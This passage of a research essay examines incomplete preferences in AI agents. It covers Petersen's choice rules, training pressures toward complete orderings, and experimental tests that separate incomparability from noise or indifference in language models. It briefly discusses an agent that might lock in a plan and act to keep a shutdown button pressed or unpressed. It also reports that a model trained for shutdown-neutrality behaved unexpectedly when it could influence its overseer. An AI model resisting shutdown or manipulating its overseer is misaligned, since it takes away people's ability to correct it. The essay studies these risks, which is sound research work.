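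Petersen treats two situations separately. In one, the agent knows the whole decision tree, and he argues that narrowing doesn't occur because the agent chooses a plan at the outset and then only carries it out. His argument is conceptual, not a theorem. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule still picked its direction arbitrarily.

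The other situation is one in which the agent discovers choices it had not foreseen. Petersen extends his rule to this case and proves three results for trees without chance events:

- If the new choices bring no new outcomes, the agent can still choose arbitrarily between all the outcomes that were permissible at the start.
- If preferences are transitive, the agent can always choose arbitrarily among available outcomes that are mutually incomparable and not worse than any other outcome.
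- If outcomes fall into classes, with every pair comparable within a class and no pair comparable across classes, at least one outcome per class always stays open to arbitrary choice.

With A, A+, B, B+ and C, the classes are A and A+, B and B+, and C alone. A+, B+ and C can all still be chosen, however long the patient's history. But the result about classes doesn't apply to all lotteries. Guaranteed failure is worse than both A and B, so it is comparable with each of them, but A and B are not comparable with each other. The result fits Thornley's shutdown proposal better, provided that the agent ranks every pair of runs of the same length and no pair of different lengths, because the runs of each length then form a class.

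Wentworth, in a comment on Petersen's post, objected that the argument about known trees removes the problem only by definition. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the narrowing happens at once. He worried that, for shutdown, the agent might settle on a plan in which someone presses the button, or one in which nobody does, and then work to keep it that way. Petersen replied that his rule isn't meant to prevent this by itself. Thornley's proposal has further requirements that govern how the agent acts, and it needs incompleteness only so that the agent doesn't mind shifts of probability between trajectory lengths.

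The two sides describe different things. Suppose an observer sees the patient exchange A+ for B and then refuse A. Any fixed weight on sight up to 5/12 explains this path. If she faces the same choices again with no memory of the first time, she may keep A+, which requires a weight of at least 5/12. A weight of exactly 5/12 explains both paths, because it makes A+ and B equally good. But someone with that weight would always choose B+ over A+, while the patient might still choose A+. The observer can't see this difference in any single path, because it appears only when the patient starts afresh with different options.

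Which of the two matters depends on how people use the agent. An assistant that starts each task without memory keeps facing new choices, so its users benefit if its preferences were incomplete at the outset. An agent that follows one plan for months gives its users only a single path. If the plan already settles a trade-off, the agent may never ask them about it.

### What training would favour

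Reward penalises dominated sequences when it depends on what the agent has at the end and increases with every utility function in the set. If a developer instead scores each exchange separately, based on a person's answer that she cannot rank the two treatments, the score does not reflect the loss from A+ to A.

Suppose an episode covers the whole money pump, and the reward is the patient's final expected utility with a weight of 5/12 on sight. A+ and B are then worth 0.475 each and A is worth 0.425. A policy that tosses a coin over each exchange loses 0.0125 per episode compared with the best policies, so the pressure to change is real but weak. At least three changes would remove the loss:

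- refusing B when it has A+;
- always refusing A when it has B;
- refusing A only if it previously gave up A+.

These changes earn the same reward in the money pump, but not when training includes other episodes. Suppose half the episodes start with B and offer only A. A policy that always refuses A earns 0.475 in both kinds of episode. A policy with the memory rule has turned nothing down in the new episodes, so it still tosses a coin between A and B and earns 0.45 there. Choosing a different fixed weight would not help, because a coin toss loses reward unless both options earn the same, and no fixed weight makes both A and A+ earn the same as B. For any fixed weighting, some complete order earns the most, and the memory rule with its coin tosses earns less.

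This policy is dominated in the same way as the earlier policy that chose at random from two menus, so training that raises every utility without fixing the weights would also push the agent away from it. This is consistent with Petersen's theorems, because they rule out dominated choices within each decision tree, whereas training treats the random draw of an episode as part of one larger tree.

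A developer could remove the pressure by penalising only dominated results. The policy would lose a point if it ended an episode with something worse than an option it could have had in that episode. The memory rule would then score the same as any complete order, so the reward would not determine which one the policy learned. The developer would still need a reward for random choice, like DReST, to favour incompleteness.

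We can only conjecture which solution a network would learn. A complete order seems simpler, because the policy needs only what it has and what is on offer as inputs. The memory rule is impossible for a network that receives no information about earlier offers. It also conflicts with Bellman's principle, which lets a planner solve each part of a decision tree separately and which many reinforcement learning methods rely on. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) warns that the principle fails when choices in one part of the tree may depend on the rest of it. He proposes computationally tractable ways to avoid dominated strategies.

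These obstacles are smaller for a language model that can read the earlier offers in its context. The record it needs is also short, because if it has turned down two options and one is worse than the other, it only has to remember the better one. With two independent utilities, it would have to remember about five of 100 rejected options on average.

Both sides argue from toy models and proofs, not from trained networks. In his exchange with Wentworth, Thornley wrote that gradient descent might make complete preferences hard to avoid and that he was still trying to find out whether it does. The DReST experiments provide only indirect evidence, because the pressure towards a complete order comes from comparing choices across environments, and their reward never did this.

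This pressure acts on policies that learn from reward how to choose. If a network supplies only the utilities, a developer can hand-code the choice rule, either the Caprice Rule or Dynamic Strong Maximality, and have the agent keep a record of the options it has turned down. Training can still make the utilities wrong, but it can't replace the rule with a complete preference ordering.

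## Testing whether a trained agent has incomplete preferences

If a designer hand-codes the unanimity rule, anyone can use the agent's utility functions to work out which options it finds incomparable. With a trained policy or a language model, an experimenter can usually observe only its choices. Suppose an agent faces the same two options many times and picks each about half the time. It may find them incomparable, be indifferent between them, have a single utility function but make random errors, or be responding to the order or wording of the question. The experimenter has to change the question to tell these explanations apart.

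### What each explanation predicts

Treatment S restores sight with probability 0.30 and hearing with probability 0.20. Treatment H has the same two chances the other way round. S+2 is S with both chances raised by 2 percentage points, S+5 raises them by 5, and so on. Four agents choose between such treatments:

- The two-utility agent has one utility for sight and one for hearing, and picks at random among the treatments that no other treatment beats on both.
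- The indifferent agent cares only about the average of the two chances, and tosses a coin when two treatments tie.
- The noisy agent also cares about the average but makes errors. If one treatment is better by d points on average, it picks that treatment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/2.5)).
- The order-following agent always picks the treatment that comes first in the question.

The table shows how often each agent picks the treatment named first in the left-hand column, averaged over every order of presentation.

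| Question | Two-utility | Indifferent | Noisy | Order-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S or H | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| S+2 or S | 100% | 100% | 69% | 50% |
| S+2 or H | 50% | 100% | 69% | 50% |
| S+5 or H | 50% | 100% | 88% | 50% |
| S+12 or H | 100% | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| S+5 or H, each mixed half and half with certain failure | 50% | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| S, S+2 or H | 0% | 0% | 24% | 33% |

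The experimenter can distinguish the agents by improving S in steps, but not by repeating the original choice between S and H. As S improves, the noisy agent chooses it gradually more often, while the indifferent agent switches to it at the first improvement. The two-utility agent keeps choosing S 50 percent of the time until the improvement exceeds 10 points, when S becomes better for hearing as well as for sight. The experimenter also needs to test the choice between S+2 and S, because an agent that didn't notice a 2-point difference would likewise stay at 50 percent when choosing between S+2 and H.

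These tests need many repetitions. About 50 answers give an 80 percent chance of telling a rate of 69 percent from one of 50 percent. Ten identical answers in a row are compatible with an agent that picks the other option a quarter of the time.

### When incomparability looks like noise

The flat stretch depends on the coin toss. In the forced-choice model of Benavoli and colleagues, a person with two utilities weights them at random each time they choose. If an agent draws its weight for sight uniformly between 0 and 1, it picks S+2 over H 60 percent of the time, S+5 75 percent of the time, and S+10 or better every time. A curve like this is hard to distinguish from the noisy agent's.

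As with the first patient's forced choices, the experimenter can tell the two agents apart by offering S+2 against S, where there is no conflict, and against H, where there is one. The agent with random weights always picks S+2 over S, whereas the noisy agent picks S+2 at the same rate against S as against H.

Statisticians use a general version of this test called strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that if an agent picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it picks x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. An agent with a single utility function meets this condition if its errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The two-utility agent picks S+2 over S every time and S over H half the time. To meet the condition, it would have to pick S+2 over H every time, but it does so only half the time.

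An agent with a single utility function can also violate the condition if its errors are larger for some options than for others. Suppose its estimate of H fluctuates widely, while its estimates of S and S+2 hardly change. It will reliably pick S+2 over S, and pick either of them over H about half the time. The experimenter can detect this by improving H as well. This agent would pick H+2 over H only slightly more than half the time, while the two-utility agent would always pick H+2.

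Even this check fails if the estimates of H and H+2 rise and fall together. An agent whose single utility function changes from one question to the next can make the same forced choices as an agent that draws a utility function from its set each time. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to offer the agent something other than a forced choice.

### Order, wording and menus

If the experimenter averages over both orders, the order-following agent produces the same flat 50 percent as an agent that finds S and H incomparable. The experimenter can tell them apart by looking at each order separately, because the order-following agent always picks S when S comes first and never when S comes second. It also follows the order when choosing between S+12 and H, so it isn't responding to the treatments at all. An agent that follows the order only when sight and hearing conflict may instead be using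 the order to settle choices that its utilities leave open.

The wording of a question can also settle a conflict between an agent's utility functions. Mentioning reading may tilt the agent towards sight, and mentioning music may tilt it towards hearing. If paraphrases change its choice between S and H but never its choice between S+12 and H, its utility functions may still conflict over S and H, with the wording determining which one the agent follows. Sensitivity to wording counts against incomparability only if it also affects choices between options that the utility functions rank the same way.

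A menu of S, S+2 and H distinguishes between several explanations at once. The indifferent agent always picks S+2. The two-utility agent splits its choices between S+2 and H and never picks S, while the noisy agent picks S about a quarter of the time. Removing S from the menu doesn't change the other agents' relative preference for S+2 over H. This may not hold for people. Joel Huber and colleagues reported in 1982 that adding a dominated option can draw people towards the option that dominates it. The experimenter should therefore check whether the agent ever picks S, as well as how it divides its choices between the other two.

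### Lotteries and a "cannot say" answer

Mixing each option 50-50 with certain failure halves every difference between the two. If the noise stays the same size, the noisy agent chooses S+5 over H 73 percent of the time, down from 88 percent. The two-utility agent still chooses S+5 50 percent of the time, and the size of improvement needed to change that rate stays the same. An agent that draws random weights also keeps its rate, because the mixture shrinks its gain in sight and its loss in hearing by the same proportion.

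The experimenter can also allow the answers "equally good" and "cannot say". An agent with two utility functions should answer "cannot say" about S and H, and keep doing so until S has been improved by more than 10 points. An indifferent agent should call S and H equally good, but choose S+2 over H. An agent with a single fluctuating utility function should name one treatment each time, though not always the same one.

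When a language model answers "cannot say", that answer needs support from the other tests, because training may have taught the model to decline sensitive questions or to sound balanced, regardless of what it would do if it had to act. The evidence is stronger if answering "cannot say" has a consequence, such as handing the decision to the patient, and if the model stops giving that answer at the same point where its forced choices become consistent.

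### Random choice as a definition

The papers on DReST use a simpler criterion, under which an agent lacks a preference between two options if and only if it would choose between them at random. Lacking a preference in this sense covers both indifference and incomparability.

Even this definition allows for more than the classical theory of revealed preference does. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains that, in the classical theory, a consumer who takes one affordable bundle of goods over another reveals a preference for it. Because the theory assumes completeness, it doesn't allow for incomparable bundles, but looking at repeated choices does.

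The main rival is the status quo definition, used by Bewley and by Wentworth and Lorell, among others. On that definition, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would keep whichever is the status quo. Cullen and colleagues give three reasons for preferring random choice:

- Some choices have no clear status quo.
- Random choice fits how we describe people. If someone picks A over B 70 percent of the time, it seems natural to say that she has no preference, since otherwise she would be deliberately choosing the worse option 30 percent of the time.
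- Random choice supports the argument that agents trained with DReST will accept shutdown, which assumes that an agent won't pay to change the odds between options if it lacks a preference between them.

They consider the third reason the most important.

The first reason is sound, but it doesn't favour random choice where a status quo exists. In the coin-collecting grids, the status quo is arguably to leave the shutdown-delay button alone. An agent that never pressed the button would then prefer shorter runs by their definition, but could lack a preference about run length by the rival one. Where there is a status quo, an experimenter can vary which option the agent starts with. A two-utility agent that starts with H gives it up only for a version of S improved by more than 10 points. If it starts with a version of S, it switches to H only when that version is more than 10 points worse than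 S. An indifferent agent would switch for any improvement. A fixed penalty for switching could also make an agent keep what it has. To check for this, the experimenter can mix both options half and half with failure, which doubles the improvement needed only if the agent faces such a penalty.

The second reason is the weakest, because others interpret the same behaviour in the opposite way. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fit a single noisy utility to language models' choices. In their model, picking A 70 percent of the time means that A has the higher average utility. The rate alone can't show which reading is right, but researchers can improve B slightly and measure the rate again. If it barely changes, a noisy preference for A becomes less plausible.

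The third reason explains why a lack of preference would be useful, but not how to detect one. It leads to a prediction about lotteries over run lengths, but the language model that Cullen and colleagues trained did not behave as predicted when it could influence its overseer. So either the model's random choices didn't reflect a lack of preference between lengths, or the model didn't satisfy the assumption about accepting a loss to change the odds.

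### Why the definition needs a threshold

A softmax never returns exactly 0 or 1, so the definition needs a cut-off. Thornley and colleagues raise a related problem for agents that estimate each action's value and apply a softmax to the estimates. The estimates converge to values that differ by a finite amount, so worse actions keep a non-negligible probability. Thornley and colleagues therefore train the policy directly, which can push a probability towards zero.

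Whether a model meets any cut-off also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting by which developers divide the scores before applying the softmax. If one answer's score is 1 higher than the other's, the model picks it 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99 percent of the time at 0.2. With a cut-off of 95 percent, the same network would lack a preference at the first temperature and have one at the second. A model that chooses between two run lengths with 60–40 odds at a temperature of 1 would choose with odds of about 98 to 2 at 0.1, and only exactly even odds stay the same at every temperature. These calculations apply directly to models that answer before they reason, as in the prompts of Cullen and colleagues, who trained their models at a temperature of 1.

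The experimenter can rely less on a cut-off by checking whether the agent's odds of choosing each run length stay the same when one offers more coins. The 1,000 test prompts of Cullen and colleagues already vary the coin values, so one could plot how often the model delays shutdown against what it gains from the delay. A flat line at 80 percent would be better evidence that the model lacks a preference than a steep line that averages 50 percent. But the higher-value coin in those prompts is always worth less than twice the lower-value one, so a demanding test would need larger differences.

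### How well one utility fits language models

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They told each model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and fitted a normal distribution to the utility of each outcome. For larger models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately, and there were fewer cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1 percent.

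They acknowledge that an agent may leave some pairs unranked, but their prompt gives it no way to report this. They measure completeness by how confidently a model picks one outcome across repetitions and framings, and found that larger models were more confident. But this measures decisiveness, which is different from completeness. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences but would get the lowest possible score, while an agent with two conflicting utilities would get the highest if it always settled conflicts in favour of sight.

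The low rate of cycles has the same limitation. If a model tossed a coin for every pair, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, so the largest models can't have been doing this for most pairs. But a model that settled every conflict by the same fixed rule could have many incomparable pairs and still form no cycles.

On a sample of pairs where models were not confident, GPT-4o often picked "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt demands a choice. In support, they show that averaging over the two orders, which turns these answers into 50–50 splits, makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. This is good evidence that the models weren't ranking these pairs, but incomparability would produce the same splits. Slightly improving one outcome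 would separate the two explanations. An indifferent model should then pick the improved outcome in either order, while a model that finds the outcomes incomparable may keep choosing by position.

One of their experiments comes close to this design. Models chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of up to 60 months. For each delay, the analysis fitted a smooth curve to the choices and took its midpoint as the amount the model values as much as $1,000 now. A long flat stretch in the choice rates would suggest a range of amounts that the model doesn't rank against $1,000 now. The smooth curve can't represent such a range, and the main analysis leaves out models whose answers gave no consistent pattern of discounting, so the raw choice rates would be worth re-examining.

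*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, in four domains. A single utility function predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and domain. It would predict only half of the choices made by coin toss, so on average at most about 11 percent of the pairs could have been incomparable and settled that way. More pairs could have been incomparable if the models settled them by a fixed rule. The paper also reports a gap between these fitted preferences and the models' behaviour, so a good fit to stated choices may not show what a model would act on.

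### Evidence for several orderings

A single ranking can predict most choices and still get their frequencies wrong. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the frequencies in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models every pair of items within each of four 50-item lists, using four wordings, both orders and random labels. Two lists were for factual questions, where the models chose which city has more people or which isotope has the longer half-life. With the other two, the models chose which joke is funnier or which person a runaway car should sacrifice.

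In nearly every case, the models violated strong stochastic transitivity too much for a single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise to explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained significant for every model and list when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time, so changes in the prompt can't fully explain them.

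They then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five orderings, drawn at random. On held-out pairs, this model usually predicted the frequencies at least as well as a single ordering did, and it improved most for half-lives and the runaway car. For the car, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human answers.

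If a model draws from several orderings, applying the unanimity rule to them gives incomplete preferences. But the factual lists show that several orderings need not reflect a conflict of values. Half-lives have one correct order, yet it took more than one ordering to describe the answers of four of the seven models. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two orderings and 41st in its dominant one, which looks like confusion about a fact. A test of incomplete preferences should therefore state the relevant facts in the question and include factual comparisons as a control.

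A violation of the condition doesn't always indicate several orderings, either. Gemma 4 31B violated it on all four lists, but the fit produced only one ordering on three of them. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish several orderings from errors that are correlated across items. The same difficulty arises with an agent whose single utility fluctuates.

They mention that models often refused to choose, especially in hard ethical cases, or said they were picking at random. Their analysis treats such answers as coin tosses. A more direct test of incomparability would count refusals for each pair and check whether they stop once one option is better in every respect.

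### Other measures of completeness

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines completeness as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. Refusals lower completeness, so it is more sensitive than decisiveness to "cannot say" answers. But answers in the wrong format also lower it, and a model that always names an option counts as perfectly complete even if it picks at random. The paper treats the scores behind a model's answers as utilities. These utilities can reproduce any set of choice probabilities between 0 and 1 on a single menu, so only comparisons across menus can show that one utility function isn't enough.

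*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines numerical judgments instead of choices. It tests whether one stable utility in dollars could reproduce the average judgments, and concludes that the judgments are inconsistent. The inconsistency is a problem for systems that use language models to estimate what a person wants, but it isn't evidence of incomplete preferences. The test assumes that every extra dollar is equally valuable, so someone with complete preferences who valued each extra dollar less than the last would also fail it.
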